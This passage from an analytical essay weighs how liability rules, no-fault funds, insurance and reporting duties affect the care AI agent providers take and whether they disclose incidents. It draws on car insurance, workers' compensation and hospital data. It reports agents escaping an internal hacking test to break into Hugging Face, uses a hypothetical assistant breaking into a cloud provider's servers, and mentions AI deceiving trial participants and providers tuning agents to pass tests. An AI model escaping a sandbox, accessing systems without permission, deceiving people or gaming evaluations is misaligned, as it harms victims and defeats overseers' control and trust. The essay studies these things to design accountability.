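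The provider with $30,000 has the same problem, because it cannot lose the other $70,000. Under a negligence rule, spending $2,000 on precautions would save it the whole expected payment of $3,000, whereas under strict liability it would save only $1,500. Negligence therefore gives the provider more reason to be careful, but this advantage disappears if victims can prove carelessness less than two-thirds of the time.

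The model leaves out fines and reputation, either of which could make a provider careful even under a flat fee. Reputation probably protects customers better than outsiders, though, because Y's subscribers may never hear about Z's losses.

### Road deaths under no-fault car insurance

By 1975, 16 American states had adopted no-fault car insurance. Injured drivers claimed from their own insurers, and in most of these states they could sue a careless driver only if the case passed a threshold, such as a minimum dollar amount. Careless drivers therefore had less to fear from lawsuits.

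Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had limited lawsuits and made insurance compulsory at the same time, which made it hard for earlier studies to separate the two effects. They therefore compared no-fault states with states that required insurance but kept the ordinary right to sue. They estimated that the limits on lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6 per cent, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year. The estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they used only the years close to each change in the law, but this left them with far less data.

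They also estimated that deaths rose by 2 per cent for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. This estimate is less certain, because deaths did not clearly rise when states made insurance compulsory. The researchers suggest that people who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully, which offset part of the effect.

Other studies have produced conflicting results. Cohen and Dehejia list a 1982 study that found more deaths under no-fault rules, a 1986 reanalysis with more years of data that found the opposite, two studies that found no significant effect, and a 2001 study that again found an increase. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, associates higher minimums for compulsory insurance with higher death rates. On balance, the evidence suggests that moral hazard on the roads is real, but its size remains uncertain.

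Careless drivers also risk their own lives, which should limit how much insurance changes their driving. An AI company's managers face no physical danger from a break-in at Z, so they might respond more strongly to money than drivers do.

### Workplace deaths under workers' compensation

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that payments to accident victims rose by 75 to 200 per cent as a share of wages. Employers now paid for many injuries for which they would previously have escaped liability.

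The effect on deaths varied by industry. A study of 26 states from 1900 to 1940 found fewer deaths from machinery under the new laws, although a reanalysis found a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. In coal mining, a study of 23 states from 1903 to 1930 associated the laws with a 28 per cent rise in the rate of fatal accidents, and another study put the rise at 19 per cent.

Fishback and Kantor think the difference depends on who could prevent accidents cheaply. A factory owner could put guards on machines, and a foreman could check on sixty workers in about two hours, while the same round took a day in a mine. Miners worked in scattered rooms and were paid by the ton, so some kept loading coal when they should have been propping up the roof. Guaranteed compensation encouraged this risk by reducing what an injury would cost them. For mine owners, paying the claims was cheaper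 than hiring more supervisors.

Later evidence is more favourable to workers' compensation. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths by occupation. They estimated that job fatality rates would be over 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation, because the safety incentive from higher premiums outweighed any moral hazard. They extrapolated this figure from differences in benefits and did not observe the same workplaces with and without the programme. Most modern studies associate more generous benefits with more non-fatal injuries, though some of that increase may come from more reporting.

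### Why the two kinds of no-fault rule had different effects

The car laws and workers' compensation both dropped the question of fault, but only the car laws weakened the incentive to be careful. They reduced what a careless driver could expect to pay, while workers' compensation increased what an employer could expect to pay. A no-fault scheme for AI agents could reduce what providers expect to pay if it replaced lawsuits with a flat fee, or increase it if it charged them for losses they now escape because nobody can prove negligence.

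The mining results also matter because people other than providers can prevent harm. Company Y is much like the factory owner, since it can add a block once and protect everyone from every copy of its assistant. The people whose data leaked could have done almost nothing to prevent it, so compensating them in full is unlikely to make them careless. Z could respond to guaranteed compensation by spending less on security, so a scheme could reduce payments to companies that fall below industry standards.

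A deployer is more like the miner, because it decides what its agent may do and saves money by letting the agent work without approval steps. If a scheme also covered all of the deployer's own losses, the deployer might remove those steps, and the provider might not find out until something went wrong. Employers in the 1910s fought to limit benefits to two-thirds of wages for this reason. A scheme for agents could cover outsiders' losses in full and deployers' losses only in part.

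### Making careless companies pay more

Recourse can correct the incentive in a flat-fee fund. Suppose the fund may reclaim the full $100,000 from a provider that spent less than $2,000 on safety. A provider that can afford to pay then saves money by taking care, as long as the fund can prove carelessness more than one time in five. A fund with engineers and access to logs is much more likely than Z to prove carelessness.

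Experience rating requires only a record of past harm, not proof of carelessness. It works well for Y, which expects twenty break-ins a year, because halving that number would quickly show in its record. The small provider's record mostly reflects luck. Over five years, a careful provider with a 5 per cent annual risk has a 77 per cent chance of no incidents, while a careless one with a 10 per cent annual risk still has a 59 per cent chance.

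Companies can also manipulate their ratings. Some employers lower their premiums by classifying workers under safer jobs than the ones they actually do. Makowsky and Bacon (2023), in *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, studied this practice using investigations of workplace accidents and found evidence that it is widespread. An AI company could similarly describe a computer-use agent to its insurer as a chatbot. Basing premiums on past incidents also gives companies a reason to hide incidents.

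Insurers could instead base premiums on the precautions a provider takes. If the small provider's premium equals its expected losses, it pays $10,000 without safety measures and $5,000 with them. The measures cost $2,000, so the provider will adopt them to reduce its total cost to $7,000, even though the insurer pays every claim. Full insurance therefore does not have to make companies careless, provided the insurer can observe their precautions.

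*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers test agents regularly and check their safeguards. Its reason is that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every four months, so claims data go out of date. The lead author works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the idea, but the reasoning is sound. The main weakness is that providers may prepare their agents for the tests without making them safer in other situations.

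Providers that cannot pay need a different remedy. A compulsory deposit of more than $40,000 would give the small provider enough at stake to be careful, and a deposit of $100,000 would also guarantee that its victims get paid. But a young company may not have that much money to set aside. Compulsory insurance is cheaper and gives the insurer a reason to check on the provider. Without such checks, insurance would spread the cost of harm but do little for safety, which is one lesson of the research on car insurance.

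A mandate also needs enforcement. Colorado and South Carolina had required car insurance since 1974, yet about 30 per cent of their drivers had none in 1997. Cohen and Dehejia found that checking insurance when people registered their cars reduced the share of uninsured drivers by a further 1.7 percentage points, while checking after accidents had no clear effect. The equivalent for agents would be developers asking providers for proof of insurance before giving them access to models. This check would not cover people who run open-weight models at home.

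### Punitive damages for risks too large to insure

Like the provider with $30,000, even the richest developer could not pay in full if its model caused a trillion dollars of harm, so the threat of liability does too little to deter it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging the developer for this risk when its model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse.

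Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, who suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

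Current law would rarely allow this. American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the actual loss. Here the multiple would be 200. A legislature could change these rules, but juries would still have to estimate a very small probability. If they put the risk at 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, at least implicitly, and that a jury can learn from how the system failed.

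A bigger problem is that the developer in the example pays for the full risk only if a smaller accident happens first and leads to a lawsuit. If the chance of that is one in ten, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Weil accepts that the method works poorly when a smaller accident is unlikely to come first, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might not prevent catastrophes. Courts could increase the award to allow for lawsuits that never happen, but the larger award might bankrupt the developer and become uncollectable too.

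Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that increase with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to provide enough capital. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) combine insurance mandates with strict liability for some AI harms and wider punitive damages. They note that people who misuse a model, such as terrorists, often have no assets for victims to claim.

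This conflicts with using the nuclear industry's cover as a model for AI, because the Price-Anderson Act limits what reactor operators owe. Weil thinks such a limit makes sense if the aim is only to compensate victims and regulators already know how to make the technology safe, which they do not for the most advanced AI. Trout and colleagues nevertheless expect governments will have to cover the largest disasters, because private insurers cannot. Both concerns are reasonable. A government guarantee to compensate victims would do less to weaken developers' incentive to be careful if developers paid for it according to their risk and the government could recover money from them after paying out.

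### Insurance for AI agents in 2026

Most existing insurance for AI agents gives companies little reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents came from "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Under silent cover, much as under the flat-fee fund, a company pays the same whether or not it has tested its agent. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

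Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies, and reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, finds that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, and that customers often haven't checked for them. An exclusion restores a company's incentive to be careful if it could pay a large claim itself, but if it couldn't, the exclusion mostly leaves victims unpaid.

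Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). These policies usually cover a loss only if it results from a security event, such as unauthorised access. Z's own policy might therefore cover its downtime after the break-in. A deployer whose agent deleted records using valid permissions would have a weaker claim.

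New policies cover agents explicitly. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes one for American businesses that deploy agents, available from 1 January 2027. The policy applies when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, among other failures. It can pay to contain the agent, preserve evidence, correct its output and notify the recipients, so it would fund several parts of the remedial duty besides compensation. The liability claims it lists include discrimination, injury and property damage but not purely financial losses like those of the identity theft victims, although the list is not exhaustive. The policy may also pay punitive damages where the law allows, which would weaken Weil's proposal unless the insurer charged riskier companies more.

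Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If this works, it would largely solve the problem that an insurer can't see how careful its customers are. Harbor has raised only $10 million, so it would need support from bigger insurers to cover many large claims.

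The insurance market still cannot cover the largest risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company's insurance had also not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. More than 80 per cent of AI deployments rely on three model providers, which increases the danger of a shared flaw.

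*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading developers insure one another through a jointly owned company. The company would enforce safety standards and review members' incidents. Each developer would lose money when another was careless, and the members would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does. But a few large members might prefer lenient standards, especially if they expected the government to pay for any catastrophe.

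### Data that would settle the dispute

Nobody has yet measured whether insurance makes AI companies less careful. A useful study would compare providers that join a scheme at different times and record how each one's fee depends on its safety. If harm rises under flat fees but not under risk-based fees, the problem is the pricing, not the guarantee to victims. If harm rises under both, the critics of guaranteed repair have a stronger case.

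An insurer could run a better test by offering a discount for software blocks to a randomly chosen half of its customers, then checking whether that half installed the blocks more often and whether outsiders suffered fewer losses than with the other half. The sample would have to be large. With the small provider's numbers, 500 careless providers would cause about 50 incidents a year and 500 careful ones about 25, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 providers in each group, the expected numbers would be two and one, and the insurer would learn almost nothing from the result.

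Researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents performed, since a growing provider will have more incidents even if its agents become safer. They would also need results from the same safety tests before and after each provider joined, and enough financial information to tell which providers could pay a large claim. Because models change so quickly, researchers should compare both groups over the same months.

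Counting claims alone could mislead researchers about whether companies have become less careful, because victims are more likely to file claims when payment is guaranteed. Studies of workers' compensation focused on deaths partly because employers could not easily hide them. The closest equivalents for AI agents are losses that someone records whether or not a repair scheme exists, such as disputed payments in a bank's files or outages in a cloud provider's logs.

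## Whether liability and compensation rules bring problems to light

Suppose Company Y finds in its logs that Alice's assistant broke into cloud provider Z's servers, and nobody else knows who did it. Y can report the break-in or keep quiet, and liability and compensation rules affect which choice costs it less.

### What it costs to report and to keep quiet

If Y reports the break-in, it pays R to repair the harm. It also faces fault costs of B, such as fines, legal fees and extra damages, because the report may be evidence that Y was careless. If Y keeps quiet, it pays nothing unless somebody discovers what happened, which has probability q. Y then owes R and B, plus any penalty for concealment, C. So reporting costs R + B, and silence costs q(R + B + C) on average.

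Suppose repair costs $100,000, as in Alice's case, and Y expects fault costs of $200,000. Suppose also that the chance of discovery is 30 per cent and the penalty for concealment is $500,000. These invented numbers illustrate how each arrangement changes Y's choice.

| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Silence if there is no penalty | Penalty above which reporting is cheaper |
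|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | $300,000 | $240,000 | $90,000 | $700,000 |
| Strict liability without fault costs | $100,000 | $180,000 | $30,000 | About $233,000 |
| Fund that pays for repair | $200,000 | $210,000 | $60,000 | About $467,000 |
| Protected report | $100,000 | $240,000 | $90,000 | About $33,000 |
| Fund and protected report together | $0 | $210,000 | $60,000 | None needed |

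Under fault liability, Y saves $60,000 on average by not reporting the break-in. Under strict liability, fault is not in dispute, so Y pays only for the repair if it reports. A fund pays for the repair whether or not Y reports, but Y still faces the fault costs. Protection for companies that report spares Y those costs if it reports, but Y still faces them if it hides the break-in and gets caught.

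Without a penalty for concealment, staying silent costs less than reporting under each of the first four arrangements. Naming Y in advance as the party that must repair the harm settles who pays, but Y can still save money by hiding the harm. Under strict liability, Y would pay $100,000 if it reported the harm and $30,000 on average if it didn't. Without a penalty, reporting costs less only when a fund pays for the repair and the law also protects the report.

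Strict liability rarely removes all the fault costs. A regulator can still fine Y, and European courts can treat a recall as evidence of a defect. If half of the fault costs remain, reporting costs $200,000 and staying silent costs $210,000, so a slightly lower chance of discovery would make silence cheaper.

Near misses are harder to bring to light because they have no victims to notice them. Suppose the assistant tries to break in and fails. Reporting this would cost Y $20,000 in legal fees and fines. If Y stays silent, the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, so even with the $500,000 penalty added to the $20,000, the expected cost of silence is only $10,400. A fund makes no difference because there is nothing to repair, but protection would reduce the cost of reporting to zero. Near misses may be most of what a reporting system can learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which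 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm.

The calculation also treats Y as a single person, when an engineer may know about the break-in before any manager does. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of lawsuits. They might not act as they said, but the result suggests that B influences individuals as well as companies.

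### Penalties for concealment

A company can face a penalty for not reporting only if it had a duty to report, and few AI companies have one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how narrow these duties were in May 2026. California's law applies to a handful of frontier developers and covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. New York's similar law starts in 2027. The EU's AI Act reaches more companies, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out many real harms. Y builds its assistant on another company's model, so it would probably have no duty to report under either state law. Y's penalty for not reporting a break-in like the one at Z could be close to zero.

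The lower the chance of discovery, the larger the penalty must be. Under strict liability without fault costs, the penalty C must exceed R(1 − q)/q, where R is the cost of repair and q is the chance of discovery. This is about 2.3 times the cost of repair when the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, and nine times when it is 10 per cent. A flat fine is therefore too small for serious harms that are easy to hide. Even a very large fine does little to deter a provider with only $30,000 to lose, because it cannot lose more than that. Strict liability fails to make such a provider careful for the same reason.

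Duties to report can also fail because organisations ignore them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general, examined 94 harmful events that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. Federal programme rules or state law required hospitals to report 15 of these events, and they reported 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. Fifteen events are too few to give a precise rate, but nursing homes have a similar problem. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of falls that left residents in hospital with major injuries.

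Hospitals also can't report harm they never record. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* examined whether hospitals had recorded harm that reviewers had already identified among Medicare patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, the hospitals' own systems missed 49 per cent of the 299 events identified among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Staff often did not consider these events to be harm, because their hospitals defined it narrowly. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and even fewer investigations led to improvements. An AI provider could similarly record a break-in as "unexpected tool use" and see no need to report it.

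Vague reporting rules give companies room to conceal problems. Wei and Heim describe a regulator whose rules did not make clear which documents about defects American car manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled cars for a problem it had denied. For AI agents, a list of specific events that must be reported would be harder to evade than a phrase such as "serious incident". The list could include any entry into a system without permission and any deletion outside the user's instructions.

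The best evidence that a duty to report prevents harm comes from data breaches. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. Complaints are a better measure than companies' own reports because victims file them, but they measure theft imperfectly because a breach notice can itself change how many people complain. Still, the second result suggests that companies read the exemptions carefully and that the wording of a duty affects what they do.

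### Hospitals that disclose errors and offer to pay

Some American hospitals have tried to make it less costly to admit medical errors. Since 2001 the University of Michigan's health system has told patients about errors and offered them compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation* (2010) uses data from 1995 to 2007 to compare the system's record before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. Legal costs apart from compensation fell by about 61 per cent.

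The study could not show that the programme caused these changes, because it had no comparison group and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later part of the study period. Its results are still evidence against the fear that admitting errors leads to many more lawsuits. Companies that overestimate B will hide problems they could have disclosed at little cost.

In *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues used a better design, comparing trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a programme with trends at similar hospitals that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals, other measures did not change significantly, and liability trends did not get worse at any of them.

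Compensation under these programmes depends on fault. *In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology* (Duff-Brown, 2017) describes research on 989 events at six Massachusetts hospitals between 2013 and 2015. The hospitals' protocol was to offer compensation only if substandard care had caused serious harm, which was true of 9 per cent of the events. In about three-quarters, the hospitals judged that the care had met the accepted standard. Only 5 per cent of events led to claims or lawsuits, and the researchers think explanations and sympathy may have prevented lawsuits based on misunderstandings.

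A low number of lawsuits is good for hospitals but does not prove that patients received what they were owed. The hospital judges its own care, and a patient who accepts its explanation may never learn that an outsider would have disagreed. The median payment in Massachusetts was $75,000, against about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits nationwide, though this may only be because more serious injuries go to court. In New York, however, an independent evaluation for AHRQ, a US agency for research on healthcare quality, examined five hospitals that had tried a similar programme. Of 125 cases, 20 became claims or lawsuits. Substandard care had caused harm in 11 of those, and the hospitals had offered compensation in only 3.

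Few of these studies measured whether staff reported more problems. One at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago did, and incident reports rose by 52 per cent while lawsuits fell by 47 per cent. AHRQ's evaluators considered the study's design relatively strong. Ten other hospitals then tried to copy the Chicago programme, but they struggled to run it without extra staff and collected too little data to show whether it worked.

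More recent reviews have not filled the gap. In a 2025 presentation, the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, called disclosure programmes best practice but noted that hospitals apply them inconsistently and that strong evidence of their effectiveness has been lacking. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review from September 2026, found no study that followed staff over time to see how an organisation's response affected the number of incidents they reported.

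AI companies may also find it hard to repeat Michigan's success. Michigan's health system employs its own doctors and owns the company that insures it, so it saves on legal fees when it admits an error. If Y admits an error, some of the savings go to its insurer, and the developer of the underlying model may object to what the report reveals. Y's contracts would have to let it disclose an incident without the developer's consent.

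### Victims as reporters

Victims can bring a problem to light even if the company keeps quiet, so their claims raise q, the chance of discovery. In the example, q starts at 30 per cent, and reporting becomes cheaper than staying quiet under fault liability once q passes 37.5 per cent. Victims' claims would raise q to that level if they revealed about 11 per cent of the incidents that would otherwise stay hidden.

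But the risk of discovery makes reporting cheaper than concealment only if the rules penalize concealment. Without a penalty, a company caught concealing an incident under fault or strict liability pays no more than it would have paid if it had reported it. Even if victims exposed nine incidents out of ten, Y would still save money on average by not reporting, because it would pay nothing for the tenth.

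Compensation claims can reveal harm that professionals have not recorded. Öhrn, Olai and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse events in spine surgery in Sweden*, examined 182 claims that patients made to Sweden's no-fault insurer after operations between 2003 and 2005. The claims involved 210 complications. The national register of spine surgery listed only 74 of them, partly because about a third of the patients were not in the register.

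The weakness is that most victims never claim. *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury* (Bismark, Brennan and colleagues, 2006) linked New Zealand's compensation claims to a review of hospital records to count patients who were entitled to compensation but did not claim it. *Few patients seek compensation for medical injuries*, a summary of that research, reports that the share who claimed was very close to estimates for New York, Utah and Colorado, where patients had to prove fault. The patients who did not claim were more likely to be Māori or Pacific Islanders and to live in the poorest areas. In one New Zealand region, there was about one claim for every twenty injuries that qualified.

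The Nordic countries have the same problem. Sweden's insurer handles 9,000 to 10,000 claims a year, but Johansson (2010), in *The Swedish system for compensation of patient injuries*, roughly estimates from international research that about 30,000 patients have avoidable injuries. In Norway, *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* reports that about 40 per cent of people who had been harmed considered complaining, but only about 10 per cent complained in writing.

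Changing the rules can make some difference. After New Zealand's 2005 reform of cover for treatment injuries, claims and acceptance rates both rose. Wallis and Dovey, in *No-Fault Compensation for Treatment Injury in New Zealand*, attribute the rise to the reform. They analysed 6,007 claims from primary care over the next four years, of which 64 per cent were accepted and 83 per cent were for minor injuries. The rise does not show that patients became more willing to speak up, because the reform made many more injuries eligible.

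AI agents might produce more claims per incident than surgery does, because one break-in can harm many people. If a leak affects 20 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of claiming, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Combined with the original 30 per cent chance of discovery, this would raise the total to about 75 per cent, and silence under fault liability would cost Y $600,000. The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to claim and that a claim can be traced to Y. A patient knows which hospital operated on them, but an identity theft victim does not know that a booking assistant exposed their details. Agents that identify themselves, and a claims office that can trace them, would therefore help reporting as much as they help compensation.

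It is less clear whether no-fault compensation makes professionals themselves more open about errors. Sweden comes closest to combining a compensation fund with protection from discipline. According to *What can we learn from patient claims?*, its insurer gives hospitals feedback from claims but does not share information with regulators or disciplinary bodies. Norway also compensates patients without assigning blame, but *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* notes that its health supervision authority still investigates malpractice, so admitting an error can put a doctor at risk. These countries also differ in which events staff must report, so comparing their numbers of reports would not isolate the effect of compensation.

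### Premiums that rise after a report

A fund may stop encouraging reporting if it later recovers its costs from the company through higher premiums. In the example, a fund makes reporting only $10,000 cheaper than silence, so silence becomes cheaper again if a known incident raises Y's future premiums by more than about $14,000. If premiums eventually recover the whole $100,000, reporting costs Y $300,000 and silence costs $240,000, the same as under fault liability. Experience rating can therefore discourage reporting, even though it makes companies more careful.

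Workers' compensation creates the same conflict. An employer whose premiums depend on its claims can improve its record by preventing injuries or by discouraging injured workers from claiming. It might pay a worker's medical bill privately, or give a crew a bonus for a month without injuries, which pressures anyone who gets hurt not to report it. Makowsky and Bacon provide evidence that some employers misdescribe dangerous jobs to manipulate their premiums, but this evidence does not measure how many injuries employers hide.

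A fall in reported minor injuries under such premiums could come from fewer accidents or fewer claims, so it would be much weaker evidence of safety than the lower death rates that Viscusi and Moore estimated. For agents, the equivalent of a minor injury is a small unauthorised purchase or a lost file that somebody restores within an hour. A drop in reports of these should not by itself earn a company a discount.

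An insurer can keep most of the safety incentive without penalizing providers for reporting incidents. It could base premiums mainly on tests and precautions, and raise them after an incident only if somebody else reported it first. If the increase is $100,000, reporting still costs Y $200,000 under a fund, but silence costs $240,000 instead of $210,000. A dangerous provider could keep a low premium by promptly reporting every break-in, so the insurer should also charge more if the provider fails to fix the cause by an agreed date.

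### Lawyers and control of the evidence

A company can also make problems less likely to be discovered. After a security breach, it may ask lawyers to direct the investigation, because legal privilege can keep their exchanges with technical experts out of court. The lawyers may then advise the experts to write down as little as possible. Wei and Heim cite evidence that companies keep fewer records, but it does not show how many faults remain unfixed as a result.

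Suppose thin records reduce the chance of discovery from 30 to 20 per cent. Under fault liability, silence then costs Y $160,000, so hiding the break-in saves $140,000 instead of $60,000. Under a fund, the cost of silence falls to $140,000, which is less than the cost of reporting. Reporting still costs less than silence under strict liability ($100,000 against $120,000) and with a protected report ($100,000 against $160,000). Under these two arrangements, Y's incentive to report depends less on what investigators can find.

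Burnat and Davidson (2026) analyse this problem with a more detailed model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. An AI vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can penalise the vendor only if evidence of harm emerges, which depends partly on how easy the vendor made the system to audit. The vendor therefore makes its system just auditable enough to sell and spends too little on safety. The problem is worse when switching vendors is costly, because customers then gain little from discovering a problem.

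In the worked example, the probability of harm is 60 per cent without any safety measures. With high switching costs and no independent audits, it falls only to 37 per cent. Easier switching reduces it to 27 per cent, and easier switching with strong audit rights reduces it to zero. The sizes of these reductions depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but the reasoning applies well to agents. Incident reports help because they give regulators a source of information that the vendor does not control, and liability for outcomes helps because it does not depend on the vendor's evidence. However, a victim still has to trace the harm to the vendor, which may require the vendor's logs.

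Companies can also pay for repair and keep the cause secret. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to stop the public from learning about defective products. Y could give Z its $40,000 on condition that Z never mentions the assistant. Z would be satisfied, but other cloud providers would remain exposed to the same flaw. A law that assigns in advance the duty to compensate should therefore void any clause that stops a victim from telling a regulator what happened.

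Insurers could help by requiring an explanation of the cause before they pay. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim and pool incident data across the industry. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled malpractice claims to develop medical best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. Victims' payments should not wait for the report, though, because Y could then delay compensation by refusing to cooperate. The insurer could pay the victims within its normal deadline and withhold Y's own cover for legal costs and lost business until Y explains the cause.

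### A verdict on each arrangement

| Arrangement | Does it bring problems to light? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Usually not, unless the organisation commits to disclosing errors and keeps to it | Moderate: hospital programmes did not raise liability costs, and reports rose at one hospital |
| Strict liability | Better than fault liability, if concealment carries a penalty | Weak: mostly theory |
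| No-fault fund | It can reveal harm through victims' claims, but may not make companies more open | Moderate for claims, weak for companies' own reports |
| Protected reports | Yes, and they are the best option for near misses | Moderate: mainly from aviation, with support from surveys of doctors |
| Duty to report with penalties | Yes, if the triggers are specific and somebody checks | Moderate: breach laws helped, but many hospitals ignored their duties |

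The most promising arrangement combines a fund or insurer that always pays, protection for prompt reports, and a duty to report with a penalty that rises with the harm. Victims' claims expose some of the companies that keep quiet, and those companies then face the penalty. Protection encourages companies to report near misses that no victim would notice. Y should lose protection if it misses the reporting deadline or leaves out facts it knew. Otherwise, Y could wait to report until discovery seemed likely and still be protected.

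Assigning the duty in advance is risky without the other parts. It would help Z, which already knows that somebody broke into its servers. But if Y decided that staying silent was cheaper than paying the people whose data leaked, those people could end up worse informed.

### A study that could settle the question for AI

A count of reports cannot show how much companies hide. A good study would have to identify incidents independently and then check which ones the provider reported, much as HHS OIG did with hospitals.

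Researchers could do this with decoys. They could set up online services that look like Z's, with a document that becomes unavailable at midnight and a server with a known weakness. Test customers would then ask assistants to book classes using those documents. Providers would agree to take part without knowing which services and customers were fake. Researchers would know about every break-in at the decoys, and none would have a real victim.

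The researchers could randomly assign 80 providers to four groups of 20: ordinary liability, protection for reports, a compensation fund, or both protection and a fund. According to the calculation at the start of this section, if concealment carries no penalty, reporting will be cheaper than concealment only for the last group. If protection alone leads to as much reporting as protection with a fund, the only remaining reason for a fund would be to compensate people who are harmed. In a second phase, the researchers could add a penalty for concealment for half of the providers in each group.

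Suppose each group has 20 providers with five known incidents each, or 100 incidents per group. If providers report 35 of them under ordinary liability and 60 with protection and a fund, the arrangement probably made a difference. But a single manager may decide whether to report all five of a provider's incidents, so they are not independent. The researchers should therefore compare the providers' average reporting rates. Lawmakers might have to make participation compulsory, because the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

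A cheaper method compares two lists of incidents. If providers report 60 incidents, victims file claims over 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150, of which providers reported 40 per cent. The estimate assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Large, obvious incidents tend to appear on both, so the true total would probably be higher than 150 and the share reported lower than 40 per cent.

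## How AI agent incidents were disclosed and repaired in 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As in Alice's case, the victim noticed an intruder before the company behind the agents knew anything had gone wrong. OpenAI later published a long account of the incident, and state attorneys general used parts of it against the company.

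### From the victim's notice to OpenAI's report

The break-in peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know whose agent it was. It had found no tampering with public models but was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data. It informed law enforcement, advised users to replace their access tokens and gave a contact address for anyone who thought the breach affected them.

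OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began investigating an alert about odd activity inside its research systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its models' role on 21 July. The companies made the connection by comparing records, and cloud provider Z would have to trace its intruder to Company Y the same way.

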